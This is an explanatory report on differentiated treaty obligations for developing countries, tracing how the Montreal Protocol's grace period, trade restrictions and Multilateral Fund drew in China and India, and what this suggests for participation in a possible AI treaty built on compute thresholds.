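# Differentiated obligations for developing countries and universal participation in an AI treaty

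## What differentiated obligations are and why treaties use them

Differentiated obligations are duties under one treaty that differ between groups of countries in content, timing or the support that comes with them. Environmental treaties have used them since the Montreal Protocol of 1987, which protects the ozone layer. Developing countries usually have lighter duties or later deadlines than industrial ones, and they often receive funding. The practical aim is universal participation, meaning that all or almost all states become parties. Differentiated obligations now also come up in debates about a treaty on artificial intelligence (AI). Companies in very few countries train the most capable AI systems.

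### Consent, leakage and fairness

International law has no legislature, and a treaty binds only the states that accept it. The 1969 Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties codifies this rule. Under Article 34, a treaty creates neither obligations nor rights for a third state without that state's consent (United Nations, 1980). Under Article 35, a third state takes on an obligation only if the parties intend it and that state expressly accepts it in writing. So a group of states that wants a limit to apply everywhere has to persuade each government separately, and any government can refuse.

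Willing states can sometimes go ahead without the others, but a limit in forty countries may just push the activity into a forty-first. If a factory that makes a banned chemical closes in one country and reopens in another, total output hardly falls, and the country that accepted the limit has lost the factory. This is called leakage, and how much it matters depends on how easily the activity moves. In *Existing Legal Treatment of Developing Countries*, Magraw (1989) made a broader argument. Developing countries were then a majority of the world's roughly 165 states, had more than three quarters of its people and produced much of its pollution, so environmental measures needed their continued participation to work. Their leaders also faced heavy pressure for quick growth, and Magraw thought it probably naive to expect them to resist it without special incentives.

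Countries also disagree about what is fair. Poorer countries object to paying for damage that richer ones did, while richer countries object to rules that spare their competitors. Stone (2004), in *Common But Differentiated Responsibilities in International Law*, cites President George W. Bush's March 2001 letter to senators, which opposed the Kyoto Protocol, the 1997 climate agreement, partly because it exempted 80 per cent of the world, including China and India. Stone also reports a complaint by Samoa's representative at the 2002 climate talks that, year after year, one side said it could not act alone and the other said it could not accept obligations.

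### Why ask less of some countries

The legal scholar Cullet gives two arguments for lighter duties for some states in *Differential Treatment in Environmental Law*. The first is about bargaining. When negotiations on the ozone layer and the climate began, neither was yet a crucial problem for most developing countries, so the industrial countries that wanted action had to offer terms that would entice them to join. The second is about equity. Equal rules for very unequal states produce unjust results, either because some states caused more of the harm or because some have far less to spend on repairing it.

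Diplomats express the equity argument as "common but differentiated responsibilities" (CBDR). All states share a duty, but what each must do depends on its contribution to the problem and its means. The standard version is in the Rio Declaration, a non-binding text from the 1992 UN environment conference.

Magraw tests how far equity justifies differentiated obligations by applying John Locke's rule that a person may take from a commons so long as "enough, and as good" remains for others. Suppose one country starts dumping waste in an empty sea, and others arrive later. The latecomers cannot dump as much as the first country once did, because the sea is now crowded, and under Locke's rule they have no complaint about the past. But the first country must also dump less as the number of users grows. The rule therefore requires restraint from everyone and does not by itself justify a lighter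 duty for latecomers. Magraw recognizes that justifying one requires a further claim: that the latecomer's needs are greater, that the early user is better able to cut, or that the early user caused most of the damage.

Stone raised a harder objection, which Cullet quotes and rejects. Stone asked why, even if the present distribution of wealth is indefensible, it should be corrected by excusing poor countries from efficient environmental standards when rich countries could just give more aid. Cullet answers that most of the world's countries have to see the legal order as legitimate. That seems incomplete, since generous aid might also persuade them that it is. The bargaining argument is a better answer, because a later deadline or a payment reserved for parties gives a country a reason to sign, while aid it would get anyway does not.

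CBDR is also weaker in law than its prominence suggests. In July 2025 the International Court of Justice, the UN's main court, gave an advisory opinion on climate change. Rajamani (2026), in *Untangling the Gordian knot*, reads it as settling one old dispute, because the court included states' historical emissions, along with their current emissions and capabilities, among the grounds for treating them differently. But the court also held that the principle creates no new obligations and only guides how treaties and customary environmental law are interpreted. A poorer country that wants a later deadline or a subsidy therefore has to get it written into the treaty. No such text exists for AI, and the court's reasoning about the environment does not obviously apply to it, so everything would have to be negotiated.

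### What can differ: the duty, the date, the help

Treaties can set different duties for different parties. Under a 1991 protocol on air pollution in Europe and North America, almost all signatories promised to cut their emissions of certain solvents and fuel vapours by 30 per cent from 1988 levels, while Hungary and Bulgaria promised only to hold theirs steady. Differentiated duties can also favour powerful states. Stone points to the Washington naval treaty of 1922, which allotted the most tonnage in large warships to the states that were already strongest: 525,000 tons each to the United States and Britain, 315,000 to Japan, and 175,000 each to France and Italy. Obligations can also differ in legal force. Rajamani (2013), in *Differential Treatment in International Environmental Law*, lists provisions that are binding for some parties and voluntary for others.

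A treaty can also impose the same duty on every country but let some comply later, after a fixed delay called a grace period. The world trade agreement on patents and copyright, known as TRIPS, gave developed countries until January 1996 to comply, developing countries until 2000, and the least developed countries (a UN category for the poorest states) until 2006. Grace periods can be extended. Members of the World Trade Organization postponed the deadline for the least developed countries to 2013, and then to 2021.

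The third variable is help with implementation. Many governments lack the money, technology or trained officials to do what they have promised, and Cullet notes that most environmental treaties since the early 1990s have therefore included provisions for aid and technology transfer. Under the 1992 Convention on Biological Diversity, how far developing countries carry out their commitments explicitly depends on whether developed countries deliver the funds and technology they pledged. By Cullet's account, donors have supplied money fairly steadily under various treaties, but technology transfer has remained weak.

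A treaty can also vary obligations without naming groups of countries. Magraw distinguishes openly differential rules from contextual norms, which use the same wording for every country but set duties that depend on each country's circumstances. The World Heritage Convention, for example, requires each country to protect its heritage "to the utmost of its resources", which requires more of Switzerland than of Chad. Absolute norms, such as the duty to give immediate notice of a nuclear accident that may harm other states, apply equally to rich and poor countries. Contextual wording is easy to agree on, but some lawyers dislike it because it is hard to show that a state has broken a duty to do what it can.

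A 1985 protocol required its parties to cut sulphur emissions, or the flow of sulphur across their borders, by at least 30 per cent from 1980 levels. The percentage was the same for every party, but the tonnage and effort required differed. Stone remarks that whether such a rule differentiates depends on how one measures equality.

### Three ways of sorting countries

Once negotiators have decided that duties will differ, somebody has to decide who gets which.

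Treaty drafters can list the countries that take on heavier duties. The UN climate convention of 1992 does this in Annex I, which names industrial and former communist states. With a list, every country knows which group it is in when it signs, but the groups can be rather arbitrary. Rajamani explains that the climate lists roughly followed membership of the OECD, the club of mostly rich economies, but that countries put themselves on the lists without any agreed test. This is why Kuwait, Saudi Arabia and Singapore had no emissions target when Greece and Portugal did, an oddity Stone notes.

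A treaty can use a measured threshold to decide which countries get lighter obligations. The Montreal Protocol gave a grace period to developing countries that used less than 0.3 kilograms of the controlled chemicals per person a year. Such a threshold ties the lighter obligations to the activity the treaty regulates, and a country can move above or below it over time. But it requires reliable data, and negotiators will argue over where to set it.

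A treaty can also let each country set its own obligations, which is called self-differentiation. Under the Paris Agreement of 2015, every party writes its own climate plan, a nationally determined contribution (NDC). This avoids arguments about how to categorize countries, but nothing in the method ensures that the separate promises add up to enough. Rajamani calls designs that assign set duties to groups of countries prescriptive, and designs that leave the choice to each party facilitative. Some designs mix the two, for instance by offering a menu of commitments from which each party picks the one it thinks suits it.

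How to categorise countries is still disputed. In 2025 the International Court of Justice described a spectrum with developed states at one end, the least developed at the other, and between them states that have grown much richer since 1992, some of which now emit a great deal. Judge Xue counted 40 developed states, 44 least developed and 110 in the middle, and objected that the middle category had no credible criteria and no basis in the treaties. Rajamani responds that none of the categories in the climate treaties has credible criteria. She had argued in earlier work that lighter treatment should logically end when the relevant differences between countries end, but that deciding which differences are relevant, and when they have gone, is a value judgement.

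### Membership, equal duty and effect

How many states have joined a treaty, whether they have the same obligations, and whether the treaty does any good are separate questions. The Washington naval treaty had only five parties, with openly unequal quotas, but they included the main naval powers of the day. Nearly every state has joined the climate convention, but most owe little under it. Stone calls the duties of countries outside Annex I nominal, with reporting the main example.

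An AI treaty could well attract every state and still have little effect. *Beyond a Piecemeal Approach*, by Villalobos and Maas, examines a framework convention on AI, a treaty that starts with general commitments and leaves the specifics to later agreements, called protocols. Vague commitments require little of governments, so many states can accept them. Ambitious governments may then go beyond the minimum, while others treat it as all they need to do. The paper cites research that holds the climate convention's lack of concrete obligations at least partly responsible for the slow pace of emission cuts. Protocols can also take a long time. The Kyoto Protocol entered into force eleven years after the climate convention, and the Paris Agreement twenty-two years after it. But the Montreal Protocol entered into force within four months of its parent convention, so the two-step form alone does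 not explain the delay.

Differentiated duties do not guarantee full membership. Rajamani gives universal participation as the practical reason for them, but adds that favouring some states can put off the others, which is more or less what happened with the United States and the Kyoto Protocol. Cullet traces the spread of aid provisions to a growing recognition that states often joined treaties without implementing them. Villalobos and Maas propose addressing both problems with incentives, such as making access to markets, or to some of the benefits of AI, conditional on adherence to an AI treaty's rules. Such an offer is a side payment, something of value that a state receives in return for joining.

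### Frontier models, compute and the question for AI

Understanding what an AI treaty would limit requires a few technical terms. An AI model is a program that acquires its abilities through training, in which computers adjust a very large set of numbers until the program performs well on data. Frontier models are the most capable models at a given time, so which models qualify changes as the technology advances. Training compute is the total amount of calculation used to train a model, and it is a rough proxy for the model's capability. A compute threshold is an amount of calculation, or of computing hardware, above which a rule applies. For example, the European Union's AI Act of 2024 presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^25 arithmetic operations is capable enough to pose what the Act calls systemic risk.

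A treaty with a compute threshold could give every country the same formal duty, without a list of rich and poor countries. In practice, the limit would mainly constrain the frontier AI states, those whose companies or agencies train the most capable models, above all the United States and China. Other countries could sign without changing anything, at least at first, but they would be giving up an option. A country with no frontier developer today might have one in fifteen years and already be bound by the limit, so its government may want something in return for accepting it.

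An AI treaty could set limits that bind mainly the frontier AI states and promise benefits to the rest. The question is whether all or almost all countries would accept such a treaty, and whether the limits would still be worth having once they had agreed to them.

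## The Montreal Protocol's grace period and trade ban, 1987

Chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) are stable, fairly cheap chemicals. In the 1980s they were used to cool refrigerators, propel aerosol sprays and clean circuit boards, while related chemicals called halons were used to put out fires. Both drift into the upper atmosphere and destroy the ozone that shields the ground from ultraviolet light, whichever country releases them. Industrial countries had done almost all of the damage by the mid-1980s. But poorer countries were starting to buy refrigerators, so a treaty that bound only industrial countries could have lost much of its effect within a generation.

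Governments adopted the Montreal Protocol on 16 September 1987. It offered developing countries a ten-year delay if they joined, and it restricted trade with any country that stayed out.

### The limits and their dates

The British Foreign and Commonwealth Office's *Montreal Protocol on Substances that Deplete the Ozone Layer* (1990) reprints the 1987 text, which covered five CFCs and three halons. Article 2 set separate limits on each party's production and consumption (production plus imports minus exports). The limits applied to a weighted total, in which each chemical counted according to how much ozone it destroys. For example, a kilogram of CFC-11 counted as one kilogram, and a kilogram of halon-1211 as three.

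| Maximum consumption, as a share of the base level | Industrial countries | Countries with the ten-year delay |
|---|---|---|
| CFCs: 100 per cent | July 1989 | July 1999 |
| CFCs: 80 per cent | July 1993 | July 2003 |
| CFCs: 50 per cent | July 1998 | July 2008 |
| Halons: 100 per cent | January 1992 | January 2002 |

The base level for an industrial country was its consumption in 1986. Producers could exceed the production limits by 10 per cent of their 1986 output, or 15 per cent at the last stage, partly so that they could keep supplying developing countries.

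### The delay under Article 5

The grace period in Article 5 let a developing country below 0.3 kilograms per person a year, a weighted figure for CFCs and halons together, delay each of these limits by ten years. The country had to stay at or below 0.3 kilograms throughout the delay. The Ozone Secretariat's *Handbook for the Montreal Protocol on Substances that Deplete the Ozone Layer* (1993) prints the superseded 1987 wording in brackets beside later amendments, and the 0.3 kilogram figure is the same in both.

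A country above the threshold in 1989 could still qualify by dropping below it within the treaty's first ten years. The delay was meant to let countries meet their "basic domestic needs", which seems to rule out using it to build up an export industry, though the 1987 text does not define the phrase.

When the ten years ended, the country's base level would be the lower of its average consumption in 1995 to 1997 and 0.3 kilograms per person. This gave countries below the 0.3-kilogram ceiling a slightly perverse incentive to use more in those three years, because doing so could secure them a larger allowance later.

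Most developing countries were far below the limit for the grace period. In 1986, Sri Lanka used 0.02 kilograms per person, Thailand 0.05 and Tunisia 0.11, according to the UN Environment Programme (UNEP). Malta, at 1.30, and the United Arab Emirates, at 1.18, were far above the limit and had to follow the industrialized countries' timetable. Bahrain used 0.26 kilograms per person before weighting and 0.31 after, so it missed the grace period only because of the weighting.

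The data behind the threshold were incomplete. According to the *Report of the Executive Director of the United Nations Environment Programme* (1990), 49 countries should have reported their 1986 figures by April 1990, but only 18 had supplied all the data.

### How much growth the ceiling allowed

Because the ceiling was per person, it allowed a populous country a great deal of growth. For a country of 800 million people, roughly India's population at the time, the sum is:

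800,000,000 people × 0.3 kg = 240,000,000 kg = 240,000 tonnes a year

According to UNEP figures in the India Environment Portal's *Drop in consumption level of CFCs, halons*, industrial countries consumed 971,342 tonnes of CFCs and 198,609 tonnes of halons in 1986, or about 1.17 million tonnes together. The developing countries that reported used 18,791 tonnes of CFCs. These figures exclude China and India, which had not yet sent in their data. *The road ahead*, an article in the Indian magazine Down To Earth, gives almost the same total for 1986, 1,159,070 weighted tonnes, but doesn't list the countries it covers.

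A country of 800 million people could therefore have raised its use to about a fifth of the industrial world's 1986 total and still kept its grace period. By comparison, American factories made 311,021 weighted tonnes of the five CFCs that year, according to Seattle Central College's *US Production of Group I CFCs*.

China had more than a billion people, so its ceiling would have been above 300,000 tonnes. At their ceilings, China and India together would have used more than 540,000 tonnes a year, while the full 50 per cent cut in industrial countries' CFCs would have saved about 486,000. If both countries had joined and used their whole allowance, they would have offset the treaty's main cut, at least until their own limits began in 1999.

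That was a legal maximum, and limited supply made it hard to reach. Down To Earth puts production just before the treaty at 984,327 weighted tonnes, in about 50 countries. The extra 10 to 15 per cent that producers were allowed to make therefore came to roughly 100,000 to 150,000 tonnes for all developing countries together. A country of India's size could have approached its ceiling only by building its own CFC factories, unless industrial countries cut their own use faster than the treaty required.

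### Trade with countries outside the treaty

The treaty's definition of a controlled substance excludes chemicals inside a finished product, so the CFC in a refrigerator counts toward the consumption of the country whose factory filled it. Without trade rules, a party could have met its consumption limit just by importing its refrigerators from a country outside the treaty. Article 4 was meant to prevent this by restricting trade with non-parties in stages.

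The first stage covered bulk chemicals. The protocol entered into force on 1 January 1989, and within a year every party had to ban imports of CFCs and halons from non-parties. From 1993, countries with the ten-year delay could not export them to non-parties either. The 1987 text still allowed industrial countries to export to non-parties, but from the same date, under Article 3, they could no longer subtract those exports when calculating their consumption. Each tonne that a French company sold to a non-party would use up a tonne of France's allowance, in the same year that the allowance fell to 80 per cent.

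The protocol also restricted trade in products that contain the chemicals, such as refrigerators and car air conditioners. The parties had until 1992 to draw up a list of these products. Within a year of the list taking effect, every party that had not formally objected to it had to ban imports of the listed products from non-parties.

A ban on products made with the chemicals but not containing them, such as circuit boards cleaned with a CFC solvent, is hard to enforce because a customs inspector may find no trace of the solvent. The parties promised only to decide by 1994 whether restricting these products was feasible.

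Article 4 also required parties to discourage exports of CFC technology to non-parties, and to give no new subsidies, credits or guarantees for exports that would help a non-party produce CFCs.

A country that exported refrigerators would have lost its customers in the member states from about 1993 if it stayed out of the protocol. An importer could still have bought finished refrigerators from parties, because Article 4 did not ban those sales. But refrigerators leak and need refilling, and a non-party that bought its coolant abroad would have had fewer suppliers from 1993.

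Under the ban's one exemption, a non-party could keep trading if a meeting of the parties found that it fully complied with Articles 2 and 4 and had submitted its data. But Article 2 contains the industrial countries' timetable for cuts, and only parties could delay those cuts by ten years. A poor country that stayed out would therefore have had to make cuts on the rich countries' schedule to keep trading, whereas if it joined, it could keep trading and wait ten years.

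### Who had joined by early 1990

This did attract some developing countries. UNEP's *Status of Ratification of the Vienna Convention and the Montreal Protocol* (1990) shows that Mexico was the first country to ratify, in March 1988, three weeks before the United States. Egypt, Uganda, Nigeria and Kenya followed later that year. On 1 April 1990 the protocol had 56 parties (55 states, roughly 25 of them developing countries, and the European Economic Community). Argentina, Indonesia and the Philippines had signed but were still not parties in June.

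The protocol had only 36 parties in May 1989. The first import ban began between then and early 1990 and may have helped increase membership, but the timing alone does not prove it. The ban on products had not started by early 1990, so membership at that point is a poor test of how well the threat of that ban worked.

According to UNEP's executive director, the 56 parties accounted for 89 per cent of estimated world consumption in 1986. That figure measures past use, and the two countries whose use had the most room to grow, China and India, were not parties. UNEP's *Montreal Protocol on Substances that Deplete the Ozone Layer Final Act* (1987) lists China as a full participant in the Montreal conference and India only as an observer. In September 1989 China joined the protocol's parent treaty, the Vienna Convention of 1985, which sets no limits on particular chemicals, but it did not join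 the protocol. India had joined neither by June 1990.

### Why the offer did not bring in China and India

The 1987 text committed no party to fund developing countries. In Article 5 the parties "undertake to facilitate" subsidies, aid and credits for them, but the text specifies no sum, fund or contributors. The treaty required money only for its own running costs. In May 1989 the European Economic Community declared that its financial participation might not go beyond a small share of administrative costs (its member states paid separately). Payments towards the running costs were slow to arrive. By spring 1990 seven parties had paid a total of about $176,000 into the treaty's trust fund, and UNEP was lending the secretariat money.

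The promise on technology was just as loose. Parties agreed to facilitate access to safe substitutes, but no company had to license one. For China or India, joining meant agreeing to give up a chemical that its own factories could make, without knowing who would sell the replacement or what it would cost. Patents were enough of a concern that UNEP scheduled a meeting of environment and patent officials on technology transfer for April 1990.

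Both countries were also at an early stage of mass refrigerator ownership, and demand for coolant was rising with it. The ten-year delay allowed for some of this growth, but a CFC plant built in 1992 would have faced a freeze in 1999 and a 50 per cent cut by 2008, possibly well before it wore out. Leaving the treaty would have been difficult too. On a literal reading of Article 19, a country with the delay could give notice only after the limits had applied to it for four years, which means 2003 at the earliest. In the meantime, a two-thirds vote, backed by parties with at least half of total consumption, could tighten the limits for everyone, including those who had voted against.

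The trade restrictions were probably a weaker threat to China and India than to most countries. Both had large home markets and could make enough CFCs to supply their refrigerator industries without imports. Staying out of the treaty would have lost them export sales, but it would also have left them with no limit on CFCs.

*India and the North-South Politics of Global Environmental Issues* (Rajan, 1994) gives some reason to doubt that India was simply holding out for better terms. It examines Indian policy on ozone, climate and biodiversity up to 1992 and finds a fairly moderate bargaining strategy. Indian officials were sometimes unsure where the country's interests lay, and they did not treat cooperation purely as a way to win concessions. That fits the early record, since a government intent on concessions would presumably have sent more than an observer to Montreal. But uncertainty about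 costs is also a reason not to sign, and a promise merely to facilitate aid did little to reduce it.

At their first meeting, in Helsinki in May 1989, the parties recognized an "urgent need" for international financial mechanisms and set up a working group that was allowed to consider a fund. The group soon found that nobody knew what compliance would cost developing countries. UNEP approached 16 countries about national cost studies, and nine had begun one by spring 1990. By March 1990 the group had a draft list of the extra costs a fund might cover and an estimate for the first three years. The parties did not agree on the Multilateral Fund until they met in London that June.

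## The Multilateral Fund and the entry of China and India, 1990 onwards

China and India attended the London meeting in June 1990 but had not yet joined the Montreal Protocol. UNEP's *Report of the 2nd Meeting of the Parties to the Montreal Protocol* (1990) lists 54 parties at the meeting and 42 non-parties, including these two. Mostafa Tolba, UNEP's head, told the delegates that two of the countries outside the treaty held more than a third of mankind. He thought newly industrializing countries would need incentives to skip CFCs altogether.

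The existing parties meant to replace the 50 per cent cut with a complete phase-out, which a large new producer outside the treaty would undermine even more. *Why the Montreal Protocol Is Not a Template for Multilateral Environmental Agreements* (Pfluger, 2010) cites projections that growth in China, India, Indonesia and Brazil would double CFC output from its 1986 level even if all four kept to the 1987 terms.

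### What China and India asked for

China had settled its position well before the London meeting. Zhao and Ortolano, in *The Chinese Government's Role in Implementing Multilateral Environmental Agreements*, reconstruct the decision from interviews with officials. In 1987 China's cabinet, the State Council, asked the National Environmental Protection Agency (NEPA) to coordinate a study of the costs and benefits of joining. The ministries disagreed, but eventually decided that China would not sign until the treaty guaranteed financial and technical aid. Chinese delegates proposed an international fund at the Helsinki meeting of 1989, and China and India then lobbied for it together. They argued that industrial countries had done most of the damage and should bear most of the cost, and that poorer countries had to deal with poverty and disease first.

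According to an opinion article in The Hindu, India asked for $1 billion, and the industrial countries offered $240 million for 1991 to 1993, with more to follow. The article treats this as evidence that the rich countries were never going to pay for the damage they had done. But the two figures are hard to compare because the offer covered three years and the article gives no period for the $1 billion. The Fund's cumulative adopted budgets passed $1 billion during its third three-year period, which ended in 1999.

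India's demand that the treaty make technology transfer mandatory nearly wrecked the negotiations. The leading substitutes for CFCs were HCFCs, which do about a tenth of the damage to the ozone layer, and Western companies held the patents. The Los Angeles Times' *Ozone Accord Spurs Drive on Global Heating* explains that those companies had spent millions on research and did not want to equip factories that would then undercut them. Developing countries replied that they were in debt and could not keep buying Western products forever. India's environment minister, Maneka Gandhi, told the industrial countries to sell the technology or change their patent laws. The chief American negotiator, Richard Benedick, later recalled that industrial countries regarded the demand for mandatory transfer as "environmental blackmail".

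One developing-country delegate pointed out that rich countries could pass laws to stop companies from exporting harmful technology, yet said they could not guarantee the transfer of safe technology. These positions do look inconsistent, but an export ban is legally simpler than forcing a company to share a patent, which takes something valuable from the company and probably requires the government to compensate it.

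### What the London Amendment promised

The parties wrote the agreement into the treaty as the London Amendment. A month earlier, Tolba had proposed much stronger wording. In UNEP's *Draft Decisions on the Financial Mechanism* (1990), a developing country's obligation to meet the timetable "will be subject to" financial assistance and technology transfer. On a natural reading, a country that did not receive the help would not have had to make the cuts.

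The final text, in the Ozone Secretariat's *Annex II* (1990), is more cautious. Under Article 5(5), developing countries' capacity to comply with the limits, and their implementation of them, "will depend upon the effective implementation of the financial cooperation" in Article 10 and of the technology transfer in Article 10A. The obligation remains, but the parties acknowledge that poorer countries may be unable to meet it without help.

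If a country has taken all practicable steps and still cannot comply because the money or technology has not arrived, it can notify the secretariat in writing. The other parties must consider the case at their next meeting and decide what to do. In the meantime, they cannot use the treaty's non-compliance procedure against the country. The amendment also required the parties to review by 1995 how well the aid was working, after which they could revise the developing countries' timetable.

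Article 10 set up a financial mechanism, which includes the Multilateral Fund and must meet "all agreed incremental costs", the extra costs of complying compared with carrying on as before. Contributions must be additional to existing aid. The word "agreed" limits the promise, since a country can't decide alone which costs will be covered. Article 10A is vaguer, requiring each party to take "every practicable step" to see that the best available substitutes reach developing countries quickly and on "fair and most favourable conditions". It doesn't require companies to license their technology, and The Hindu's article says India's demand for mandatory transfer failed after China softened its stance. However, the Fund can pay for patents, designs and royalties, so a factory could buy a licence at the donors' expense if the patent owner was willing to sell.

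Developing countries also gained more say over future limits. The 1987 voting rule had favoured the big users because it included a consumption test. The London Amendment replaced that test with a requirement for separate majorities of Article 5 countries (the developing countries that had the ten-year delay) and of all other parties, so either group could block a change.

In return, the London agreement required much more of developing countries. The 1987 protocol would have cut their CFC use to half the base level by 2008. The new timetable required industrial countries to stop using CFCs by 2000, and the ten-year delay gave Article 5 countries until 2010. Joining now meant giving up CFCs entirely, which strengthened the case for paying these countries' conversion costs.

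The United States was determined to keep the Fund from setting a precedent, above all for climate change. One American told the Los Angeles Times that the delegation did not want to "put a siphon into the U.S. Treasury". The United States set four conditions for taking part, including that the sums be limited and reasonably predictable, and the amended preamble accordingly describes the money needed as predictable. The last paragraph of Article 10 states that the mechanism is without prejudice to arrangements for other environmental problems.

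### Who pays and who decides

The first budget was $160 million for 1991 to 1993, or about $53.3 million a year. The parties divided the cost using the UN scale of assessments, the formula for each member's share of the UN's own budget, and capped any country's share at 25 per cent. Some delegations wanted to base the shares on each country's use of the chemicals in 1986, which would have been closer to making polluters pay.

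| Country | Share of the Fund | Yearly contribution, 1991–1993 |
|---|---|---|
| United States | 25.00% | $13,333,333 |
| Japan | 13.39% | $7,142,633 |
| Soviet Union | 11.76% | $6,270,202 |
| West Germany | 9.51% | $5,071,395 |
| United Kingdom | 5.72% | $3,050,369 |
| United Arab Emirates | 0.22% | $119,253 |
| Bahrain | 0.02% | $12,553 |

The last two rows show a drawback of the 0.3-kilogram threshold. Bahrain, which had narrowly missed the grace period, now also had to pay into the Fund instead of drawing on it. One state that had not joined complained in London that its consumption placed it between the two categories, and asked the parties to accommodate such countries.

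The parties could raise the $160 million by up to $80 million as more countries joined. In her speech to the meeting, British Prime Minister Margaret Thatcher similarly offered at least $9 million over three years, rising to $15 million if other major consumers joined. China and India were the obvious candidates, though the terms did not name them. The Los Angeles Times' *53 Nations Pledge to Ban Ozone Destroyers by 2000* reported the size of the Fund as the full $240 million, although a third of that depended on new members. This report is the source of the figure in the Indian complaint.

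An Executive Committee of seven Article 5 countries and seven other parties runs the Fund, and the chair alternates each year between the two groups. If the members cannot reach consensus, a decision needs two-thirds of the votes and a majority within each group. With all fourteen present, that means ten votes, including at least four from each group. Several developing countries had asked for a committee directly under the parties' authority. This arrangement gave developing countries, as a group, a veto over the rules for spending the money, a power that aid recipients do not usually have.

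The committee leaves most of the practical work to existing agencies. Under the 1990 terms, the World Bank was to manage the financing of factory conversions, the UN Development Programme to help with feasibility studies, and UNEP to collect data and share information. A country seeking support first draws up a country programme, which sets out its use of the chemicals, its policies and the offices responsible. The committee considers that programme and must approve any project with agreed incremental costs above $500,000. For a smaller project, it reviews a funding decision if the country disputes it.

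### From a factory's costs to a grant

The parties adopted a list of costs that the Fund could cover and some principles for calculating them. An invented refrigerator factory shows how they fit together. The factory cools its refrigerators with a CFC and wants to switch to a substitute:

| Item | Amount counted |
|---|---|
| Altering the production line | $700,000 |
| Licence and royalties for the new process | $100,000 |
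| Retraining staff | $50,000 |
| Dearer coolant, at $75,000 a year for an agreed two years | $150,000 |
| Savings from the new process | −$100,000 |
| Grant | $900,000 |

This project would go to the Executive Committee because it costs more than $500,000. The committee would first ask whether the factory had picked the most cost-effective option. If a line costing $600,000 would be adequate, the grant would fall to $800,000. The factory has to deduct any savings and cannot count the same cost twice. The Fund covers the more expensive coolant only for a transition period, so from the third year the owner pays the difference or passes it on to customers.

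The rules are also meant to keep the Fund from paying for growth. A chemical company that scraps a CFC plant can claim the cost of a new plant with the same capacity, but it would have to pay for any expansion itself. To apply this rule, the committee has to judge what the company would have done without the treaty, and the company knows far more about that than the committee does.

The system worked rather badly in China at first. According to Zhao and Ortolano, China's output of ozone-depleting chemicals in 1996 was 94 per cent above the voluntary target in its country programme, and its consumption was 65 per cent above. More than a thousand small foam factories received nothing, and many had never heard of the Fund. Industrial ministries, which supplied the data, had reason to overstate consumption because higher figures could bring in more money.

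In 1998, starting with halons, China began agreeing plans with the Fund that each covered a whole industry, and it received the money in yearly payments if it met annual targets. Local environmental offices, which NEPA had previously kept out, began to check factories' figures. China met its first binding limit, the 1999 freeze on CFCs. Because these reforms overlapped, its compliance can't be attributed to the yearly payments alone, but the payments gave the government a reason to care about actual reductions as well as funding applications.

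### Why China joined in 1991 and India in 1992

Both delegations said in London that they would recommend the amended treaty to their governments. The Indian representative said that the original text had discriminated against developing countries and that the new one met many of their concerns. Pfluger writes that both countries signed in June 1990, but UNEP's record of the meeting contains only their promises to recommend the treaty. China ratified in June 1991 and India in 1992.

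They had quite different reasons to hesitate. The table draws mainly on Pfluger's comparison.

| | China | India |
|---|---|---|
| CFC factories in 1989 | 12 | 4 |
| Businesses using the chemicals | Identifiable industries, including refrigerator exporters | Two-thirds small or informal firms, with little export trade |
| Environment agency | Saw a chance to gain authority | Saw a costly and unpopular task |
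| Scientists | Pressed for action | Preferred to work on national and local pollution |
| Main worry | Slower growth | Cost, sovereignty and dependence on foreign chemicals |

The evidence that the Fund mattered is strongest for China. Zhao and Ortolano heard about the ministries' condition from officials at NEPA, the State Planning Commission and the Ministry of Chemical Industry. NEPA gained staff and influence by managing the Fund's projects, so its officials might have exaggerated the Fund's importance. But the other two bodies had originally been wary of the treaty. The Commission thought it would hold back the economy, and the Ministry feared factory closures. The order of events also fits, since China demanded a fund, got one and ratified within a year.

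Trade also gave China a reason to join. The Ministry of Light Industry, which oversaw refrigerator makers, wanted to ratify because parties would otherwise stop importing Chinese refrigerators. Although China had a dozen CFC factories, imports made up 40 per cent of its CFC consumption in 1991. From 1993, the London Amendment banned all parties, including industrial countries, from exporting CFCs to non-parties. If China had stayed out, it would have lost much of this imported supply and faced a shortage, at least until it could build more plants.

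India's decision is harder to explain. Pfluger concludes that aid and the threat of trade sanctions together outweighed all of India's objections, including a fear of "green imperialism", in which rich countries use environmental rules to keep poorer ones dependent. The role of aid is plausible. But according to Pfluger's own table, Indian users of the chemicals had little export trade, so the loss of export markets was a weak threat. The Hindu's article suggests another pressure: once China had softened its position, India stood out as the last major holdout. That would also fit the uncertainty Rajan found among Indian officials.

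Pfluger doubts that the same combination would work elsewhere. Replacing CFCs meant swapping some chemicals for others, and consumers didn't care which coolant was in their refrigerator as long as it worked. Every country eventually had to reach zero, so there was no permanent quota to divide. A problem without cheap substitutes would need far larger payments, which donors might refuse to make.

### How much of the membership the Fund explains

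Roughly 25 developing countries had joined the protocol by April 1990, before the Fund existed, although the Fund is often credited with bringing in the whole world. Some of the later ones may have expected a fund after the Helsinki meeting, but the first ones ratified in 1988 with no guarantee of money. For them, the grace period and the prospect of trade restrictions seem to have been enough, perhaps because they used so little of the chemicals that they had to give up almost nothing by joining.

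When the London meeting opened, the protocol had about 60 parties, and Tolba counted a hundred UN members that had not yet joined. Membership became universal in 2009, and the Multilateral Fund now puts it at 197 nations. Most developing countries therefore joined after the Fund was on offer, but the other inducements arrived at about the same time. The tighter export ban began in 1993, industrial countries phased out halons in 1994 and CFCs in 1996, and substitutes came onto the market. A small country that imported all its coolant might well have joined in 1995 for any of these reasons, and its accession date is not enough to tell which.

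A later Chinese decision suggests that the Fund's aid was not enough when a country had no workable substitute for a chemical. Amendments agreed in the 1990s extended the protocol to methyl bromide, a pesticide that Chinese farmers used widely. China had still not ratified them when Zhao and Ortolano were writing, more than ten years after it joined the protocol. Ratifying would have made it eligible for further aid on methyl bromide, the same kind of offer that had worked in 1991. But China had no commercially viable substitute that it trusted under Chinese conditions, and the agriculture ministry and the state tobacco monopoly were opposed.

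The Fund was probably necessary for China to join as early as it did, and it made joining easier for India. It seems to have mattered much less for the small countries that joined first. Almost any mix of aid, trade pressure and falling costs could explain when the other countries joined.

### The Fund's budget from 1991 to 2029

Donors did not always pay on time. In December 1994 the Executive Committee was nearly $10 million short of the funds needed for eligible projects, and China offered to delay its own grants that year so that other countries could receive theirs. Some specialists suspected that donors had slowed their payments once developing countries had ratified. Chinese officials had a similar worry, which was one reason they wanted to phase out the chemicals early, while the money was still available.

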